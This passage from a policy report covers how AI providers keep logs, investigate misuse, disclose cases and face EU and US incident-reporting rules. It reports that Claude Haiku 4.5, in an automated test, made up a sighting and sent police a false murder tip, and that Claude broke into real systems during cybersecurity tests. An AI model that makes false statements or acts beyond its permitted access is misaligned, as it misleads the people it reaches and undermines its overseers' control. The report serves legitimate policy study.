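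The provider could also keep a hash of each exchange. If police later found a transcript on a suspect's laptop, they could compare its hash with the provider's, even though the provider no longer had the text. The hash should include a secret value, because otherwise anyone who obtained the hashes could guess short prompts and check whether the guesses were right. A hash can't help if no copy of the text survives, and it can't show how a transcript differs from the original.

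Log metadata is private too, because a list of times and network addresses can reveal where somebody slept and when they changed jobs. Metadata also identifies people better than the rest of the record does, so keeping it longer helps investigators learn who was responsible more than it helps them understand what happened.

### Pseudonyms and sealed storage

With pseudonymous identifiers, the provider replaces each account's name with a random code that stays the same across sessions. A separate team holds the table that connects codes to people. An investigator can follow a suspicious account for weeks and ask that team for the name only when the evidence justifies it. The provider can also assign codes to payment cards and devices, so that an investigator can link two accounts that share a card without seeing the card number.

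Pseudonyms protect users from casual curiosity and reduce harm from false matches, because the investigator can discard a wrong match before learning whose account it was. They protect users less well when the chats themselves contain identifying details, such as a pasted résumé. Sidhu and colleagues acknowledge that logging user data raises privacy concerns even when an organisation uses pseudonyms. The table linking pseudonyms to accounts has to last as long as the logs. If the provider loses it, investigators will have a detailed record of what someone did without knowing whose account it was.

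Sealed storage goes further by encrypting the content so that no single party can read it. The provider generates a random string as long as the encryption key and combines the two. One party holds the random string and the other holds the combined result. Neither piece reveals anything about the key alone, but together they restore it. The two parties might be the provider and an independent body that checks whether a request is justified and narrow enough. Each account should get its own new key every day, because with a single shared key, opening one suspect's chats would open everyone's.

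This is probably the best of the five designs for a reconstruction that starts with a known account, because the full content survives. It is weak for detection because staff can't search a sealed store for a malware server's address or compare thousands of accounts for similar prompts. They would have to do that before sealing the chats or rely on log metadata. The design also adds delay, which matters if an attack is still going on.

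Requiring two keyholders to unlock the logs would not have protected users from the orders in the copyright case, because a judge who can order a provider to produce its logs may also be able to order both keyholders to unlock them. OpenAI already restricted access to its segregated store in 2025, but users' privacy still depended on how hard OpenAI fought in court. OpenAI had no chats to hand over from API customers with zero data retention.

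### Access logs and notice

An access log records which employee opened which chat, when and why. It lets an auditor check whether staff looked at more than they needed, and it doesn't require the provider to delete any evidence. The log is most useful if someone outside the investigating team reads it and the provider publishes totals. A provider that reported opening 40,000 chats in 900 investigations, for example, would give the public a better idea of how much investigations intrude on users' privacy than a retention policy does.

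Notice means telling users that somebody has read or disclosed their chats. A provider would usually have to delay it in a criminal case, perhaps until an arrest or a fixed deadline, so that a suspect doesn't wipe a laptop. There is less reason to delay notice to people whom an investigation has cleared. It gives them a chance to correct a mistake, although some would be alarmed to learn that they had been suspected.

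The users in the copyright case had little chance to object. One person tried to intervene against the preservation order, but Wang refused on procedural grounds. Once the 20 million chats were de-identified, notifying the people behind them would have been difficult, because de-identification is meant to remove the details that show who they are. A provider that keeps a protected table linking pseudonyms to users could still reach them, but a court or a thief could use the same table to identify them.

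## What public disclosures show and leave out

Hardly anyone outside a provider can read its stored chats, so the public has to judge an investigation by what the provider chooses to publish, which for misuse is usually a threat report. OpenAI has published threat reports since early 2024. Anthropic published three in 2025 and a long one in September 2026. Google publishes its reports in its AI Threat Tracker series.

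### How threat reports present a case

OpenAI describes its scam cases under four headings: the actor, the behaviour, the "completions" (what the users had the model write) and the impact. None of these headings requires a date or the number of accounts, and OpenAI often leaves out both.

In February 2026 OpenAI described banning a "cluster" of ChatGPT accounts and one API customer over a scam, probably run from Cambodia, that posed as a dating service for Indonesian men. OpenAI wrote at the start that the scam was "likely defrauding hundreds of victims a month", but was more careful when discussing the impact. Its main evidence was what the scammers had typed, which suggested that they were talking to hundreds of targets at once and taking thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI could not verify this. The opening claim is stronger than the evidence, because people who talk to a scammer haven't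 necessarily paid.

OpenAI had better evidence of a second scam, in which fake law firms offered to recover money that people had already lost to fraud. The FBI and at least one real law firm that the scammers impersonated had issued public warnings about it. The warnings confirm that the scam existed, but not how much its victims lost.

Google Threat Intelligence Group draws on Gemini, Mandiant's investigations and its own research, and readers can't always tell which of these a finding comes from. In May 2026 it reported that APT45, a North Korean hacking group, had sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software flaws and test attack code. It didn't disclose the dates, the number of accounts or which model had received the prompts.

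### Six cases compared

The table rates what the provider itself published, said publicly or filed in court about each case. "Partly" means the information is vague or covers only some of the activity.

| Item | Tumbler Ridge | ChatGPT malware and influence campaigns | GTG-1002 | GTG-20006 | Distillation, September 2026 | Chikungunya platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First activity | Partly | Partly | Partly | Absent | Partly | Absent |
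| Discovery date | Partly | Absent | Given | Absent | Absent | Given |
| What prompted discovery | Given | Partly | Absent | Absent | Partly | Given |
| Number of accounts | Given | Partly | Absent | Absent | Partly | Absent |
| Basis for linking accounts | Partly | Partly | Absent | Absent | Partly | Partly |
| Volume of use | Given | Partly | Partly | Absent | Given | Absent |
| Missing records | Absent | Partly | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partly |
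| Effect confirmed outside the platform | Given | Partly | Partly | Partly | Absent | Absent |
| Who was told | Given | Partly | Given | Partly | Partly | Given |

Providers gave 11 of the 54 items in full, 23 in part and 20 not at all, though some of these ratings are debatable. They always gave some information about whom they had told, but never fully explained when the activity began, how they had linked the accounts or which records were missing.

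Most of what providers leave out is information that readers need to judge the provider. Readers need the dates of first activity and discovery to work out how long the provider took to notice the misuse. They can estimate this only for GTG-1002, at about two weeks, and that estimate depends on Graham's testimony to Congress. Readers also need to know how many accounts the provider found and how it linked them before they can judge whether it missed any.

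A detailed disclosure can still leave out basic facts about the case. Anthropic named seven pieces of malware used by GTG-20006, published one operator's online handle, and reported that the group had taken email from at least eight organisations through a single phishing platform. But it did not say in which month it noticed the group or how many Claude accounts the group used.

The public record is fullest for Tumbler Ridge, probably because Canadian ministers and dozens of families demanded answers. Nobody with similar power has pressed OpenAI about ScopeCreep.

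The security firms that read hackers' own files had the opposite problem. OALABS, for example, could date a break-in to a particular day and count the sessions, but it couldn't look up who owned the accounts. If the firms and the providers published the same kinds of details, such as dates and session counts, readers could check the firms' reports against the providers'.

The most serious omission from public disclosures is information about missing records. When a provider reports finding no evidence of something, the reader needs to know whether it searched six months of complete logs or only 30 days' worth plus a few flagged exchanges.

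### Why the cases can't give rates

Anthropic acknowledged that its September 2026 cases are not typical. It had to detect each case and then find it interesting enough to publish, so the cases don't show how common misuse is or how much of it Anthropic missed. If the next report contains twice as many hacking cases, hacking may have increased, or Anthropic may have become better at detecting it or more inclined to publish it.

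Anthropic also publishes the total number of accounts it bans, which was 11.4 million in the first half of 2026. That total includes people who broke the terms of service or used Claude from an unsupported country, so it isn't a count of dangerous users. A few operators can also account for many bans, since one relay network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

In the same six months, users filed 398,000 appeals and Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans. The overturned bans equal about 11% of the appeals and 0.4% of all bans, but neither figure is the rate of wrongful bans. Someone who uses a script to open thousands of fake accounts will rarely appeal, and an innocent person may open a new account or switch to another chatbot instead. If half of the wrongly banned users appealed and Anthropic recognised every mistake, there would have been about 84,000 wrongful bans.

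Measuring the misuse that classifiers miss is harder. A provider could have staff read a random sample of unflagged exchanges. If they read 100,000 and found no misuse, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 100,000, at 95% confidence. For a provider that handles a billion exchanges a month, that rate would mean up to 30,000 undetected cases a month. To lower that limit to 300, staff would have to read 10 million exchanges, nearly all of them innocent.

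Tips from outsiders offer a less intrusive test of a provider's detection systems because they require no extra reading of chats. Suppose victims, police and other companies tell a provider about 40 campaigns in a year, and its systems had already caught 30 of them. This suggests that the systems catch about three quarters of such campaigns. If the systems caught 300 campaigns in total that year, the real number was probably around 400. The estimate assumes that outsiders are equally likely to notice the campaigns the provider catches and the ones it misses. It would reveal little about someone who plans an attack alone and posts nothing.

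Providers could publish these counts without naming anybody. Anthropic already publishes similar counts for child sexual abuse material. Of the 15,079 reports it sent to the US clearing house for such material in the first half of 2026, 12,614 came from matches with known files and 2,018 from a classifier that looks for new ones. No provider gives a comparable breakdown for hacking or fraud.

### The reasons for withholding detail

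Providers sometimes have good reasons for leaving information out. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which concerns Claude's own behaviour, does not name the affected organisations, both to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems and because they asked not to be named. These reasons justify withholding names and technical details, but publishing the month of an incident would rarely help an attacker.

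Anthropic withheld the scientists' names in its biology cases to protect them, but it also left out the number of accounts, even though that number would not have identified anyone.

Anthropic's decision not to publish GTG-1002's indicators of compromise is harder to defend now that it has published them for other campaigns.

Secrecy is easier to justify for the signals that link accounts, because if a provider revealed that a reused payment card had exposed someone, the next attacker would use a new card. But Anthropic publicly named shared payment methods, network addresses and request metadata when it accused DeepSeek and others in February 2026. It could name the same broad types of signal in its hacking cases without revealing which detail had matched.

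An exact discovery date could also help attackers guess which request exposed them, because they could check what they did that day. Giving only the month would mostly prevent this. Attackers already know when they started and how many accounts they had, so withholding those facts mainly hides them from everyone else.

No provider in these cases has given a reason for saying so little about missing records. Anthropic could write that it had complete logs for 30 days and, from before then, only the exchanges that had been flagged. This would tell an attacker little that isn't already in its retention policy. But it would draw attention to what the company might have missed, and perhaps lead to demands that it keep everyone's data for longer.

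There is also no standard for what a provider should hand over to an outside investigator, which Dehghantanha and Homayoun list among the gaps in the field. Each provider can therefore decide what form its answer takes.

### Government requests for user data

Providers also publish counts of government requests for users' data. Content requests cover prompts, replies and files, while non-content requests cover details such as names, email addresses and payments. The table combines the newest totals from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* with the fuller reports from OpenAI and Anthropic on the second half of 2025.

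| Type of request | OpenAI, July to December 2025 | OpenAI, January to June 2026 | Anthropic, July to December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 75 received, 62 led to disclosure | 146 received | 2 received, 2 led to disclosure |
| Non-content | 224 received, 146 led to disclosure | 620 received | 20 received, 7 led to disclosure |
| Emergency | 10 received, 1 led to disclosure | 28 received | None |
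| Preservation | No figure | No figure | 7 received, covering 29 accounts |

Police requests to OpenAI rose from 309 to 794 in six months. The increase shows that police are looking for evidence in ChatGPT more often, but it doesn't show that more people are misusing it, because many of the requests may concern ordinary crimes in which a suspect happened to use a chatbot.

In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed non-content data from 307 accounts and content from 84. Even if no account is in both groups, these disclosures affected only about one user in two million.

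An emergency request comes from the police, who must already suspect that somebody is in danger. Under its 2026 policy, OpenAI answers governments only if they have valid legal process or it believes in good faith that there is a danger of death or serious injury (OpenAI, 2026).

About a third of the non-content requests to OpenAI led to no disclosure, and the table doesn't give the reasons. OpenAI may have objected to the request, found no matching account, or already deleted the data. If providers reported cases of deleted data separately, the public could see how often short retention blocks an investigation.

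A US agency can send a preservation request, which asks a company to hold an account's records for 90 days while the agency gets a warrant or other legal process. The request can save unflagged API content only if it arrives before the company deletes that content, usually after 30 days. The power to make these requests comes from the Stored Communications Act. Corley held that OpenAI had not shown that the Act covers ChatGPT, so it is unclear whether a chatbot company would have to comply.

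National security demands are even harder to assess, because US law allows companies to report them only in broad ranges. OpenAI reported between 0 and 249 for the second half of 2025, and Anthropic reported between 0 and 99 for all of 2024, so either company may have received none.

### What Anthropic missed in its own logs

The unintended actions that Anthropic disclosed on 9 October 2026 happened in its own tests and internal work, so they were not misuse by a user. They are still useful evidence about the delay between an action and its discovery, because Anthropic was searching its own records and had no hidden customer to identify.

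In one automated test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page, run by the Philadelphia police, described an unsolved murder and had a form for tips. Claude wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page didn't describe a suspect, and submitted the form with the name and contact fields empty. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had told Claude not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not prohibited submitting forms.

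Philadelphia police dated the fake murder tip from an Anthropic AI model to 18 July. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip 72 days later, on 28 September, and alerted the police on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic wrote that it had shared the finding on 8 October, after finishing its technical review. The two notification dates may differ because the two sides met on 8 October.

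Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam. This record confirms from outside Anthropic that Claude sent the form, but on its own it would have been almost useless for tracing the tip to an AI model.

Anthropic took even longer to find a more serious incident. In July it searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and reported three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. The search missed some transcripts, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Staff noticed the missing transcripts in August while collecting material for METR, an independent evaluator, and found a fourth break-in from January.

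Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, for signs of internet access such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else of similar or greater severity. Anthropic published that result on 9 September, 19 days before it found the false tip. The search may not have included that test, or it may have included it but not counted the tip as severe enough. Either way, a thorough search for break-ins can miss a false statement to the police.

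Anthropic could investigate these cases because it still had the records. If a customer's agent had sent the same tip through the API, Anthropic would normally have deleted the unflagged exchange by about 17 August, six weeks before it found its own. Records of a January incident would have been gone by the end of February.

The Straits Times misleadingly listed the White House among the organisations affected. Anthropic had written only that it briefed the White House about cases at other government agencies.

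### Logging duties in the EU

Providers have mostly decided for themselves what to record and what to publish. The EU's AI Act will reduce that freedom for "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes AI used in hiring, education and border control. Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of organisations that use the systems.

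These duties have not started. They were due to begin for most high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but a law that came into force on 27 July postponed them. The law firm Cooley identifies that law as Regulation 2026/1744. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

In the example where somebody misuses a model for 120 days and the investigation begins on day 140, six months of logs would cover all the misuse. But an "event" need not include a full prompt and reply, so a log could comply with the Act and still record only that somebody used the system at a certain time.

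General-purpose chatbots mostly fall outside these duties, because a system's intended use determines whether it is high-risk, and a general assistant isn't intended for any of the listed uses. The Act has separate rules for the models behind such assistants. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) examines cases where a company builds a hiring tool on another firm's general-purpose model. The company that supplies the hiring tool must meet the high-risk requirements, including record-keeping. The model's maker must meet both those requirements and the rules for models only if it also supplies the high-risk system.

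The logging rules would therefore not have covered the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT accounts, the hackers' use of Claude Code or the biology platform. They might help if somebody manipulated a hiring tool built on Claude, but the hiring company would probably hold the required logs, so an investigator who asked only Anthropic could miss them.

### Duties to report incidents

The Act also requires reports of "serious incidents", which Sidhu and colleagues describe as events in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a breach of fundamental rights law, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Article 73 gives suppliers of high-risk systems two days to report a disruption of infrastructure, ten days for a death and fifteen for most other cases. Article 73 has not been postponed, but the rules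 that define high-risk systems have, so it will probably have little effect before December 2027.

Makers of the most capable general-purpose models have a different duty, which is to track serious incidents and report them to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Under the code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, reports should give the incident's start and end dates, the chain of events and an analysis of the cause, including the inputs that contributed to it. These details would fill several of the gaps in the table. ComplexDiscovery reported in the summer of 2026 that the AI Office's enforcement role would still begin on 2 August, and the new law expands that role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

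But the code doesn't require companies to publish these reports, so the AI Office might learn the dates without the public learning them. It is also unclear which misuse counts. A chatbot that encouraged a killer might have indirectly led to a death, but OpenAI and the families disagree about what ChatGPT contributed at Tumbler Ridge. GTG-20006's theft of emails from European organisations may have infringed people's rights, though a company could argue that the hackers, not the model, were responsible.

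California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition covers four situations:

- somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this causes death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
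- the developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

None of the six cases in the table clearly fits. California sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. The shooter at Tumbler Ridge killed eight people, and nothing published about GTG-1002 suggests losses on that scale. The distillation campaigns copied Claude's answers, not its weights. Claude's false tip deceived the police rather than Anthropic and hurt nobody.

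New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, shortens the deadline to 72 hours. Sidhu and colleagues note that New York has adopted California's definition, so the shorter deadline will apply to the same narrow set of events.

| Rule | Could it have filled the gaps in the table? |
|---|---|
| EU logging, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | No. It doesn't normally cover general chatbots or coding agents, and it hasn't started |
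| EU incident reports, Article 73 | No. It covers only high-risk systems |
| EU duty for general-purpose models, with the code | Possibly, for dates and causes, but only in serious cases and in reports to the AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | No. None of the cases clearly meets its definition |
| New York's RAISE Act | No. It uses the same definition and starts in 2027 |

All of these reporting deadlines also run from when the company learns of the incident, so neither California's law nor New York's would have shortened the 72 days before Anthropic noticed the false tip. Anthropic told the police nine days after finding it. If the tip had been reportable, that would have met California's deadline but missed New York's.

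The definitions mostly require actual harm, so they leave out near misses. A spam filter stopped the false tip from reaching a detective, and ChatGPT refused to plan the campaign against Takaichi. Both near misses are informative because they show what a model or user tried to do before anyone was hurt. Sidhu and colleagues point out that other high-risk industries systematically collect reports of near misses, but AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

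A law aimed at the gaps in the table could instead require large providers to state, for every case they publish, the months when the activity began and was discovered, the number of accounts, and whether any records had expired. It could also require yearly totals of investigations, including those that failed for lack of records. Most of these facts are already in providers' case files, and publishing them wouldn't require providers to keep any more chats.
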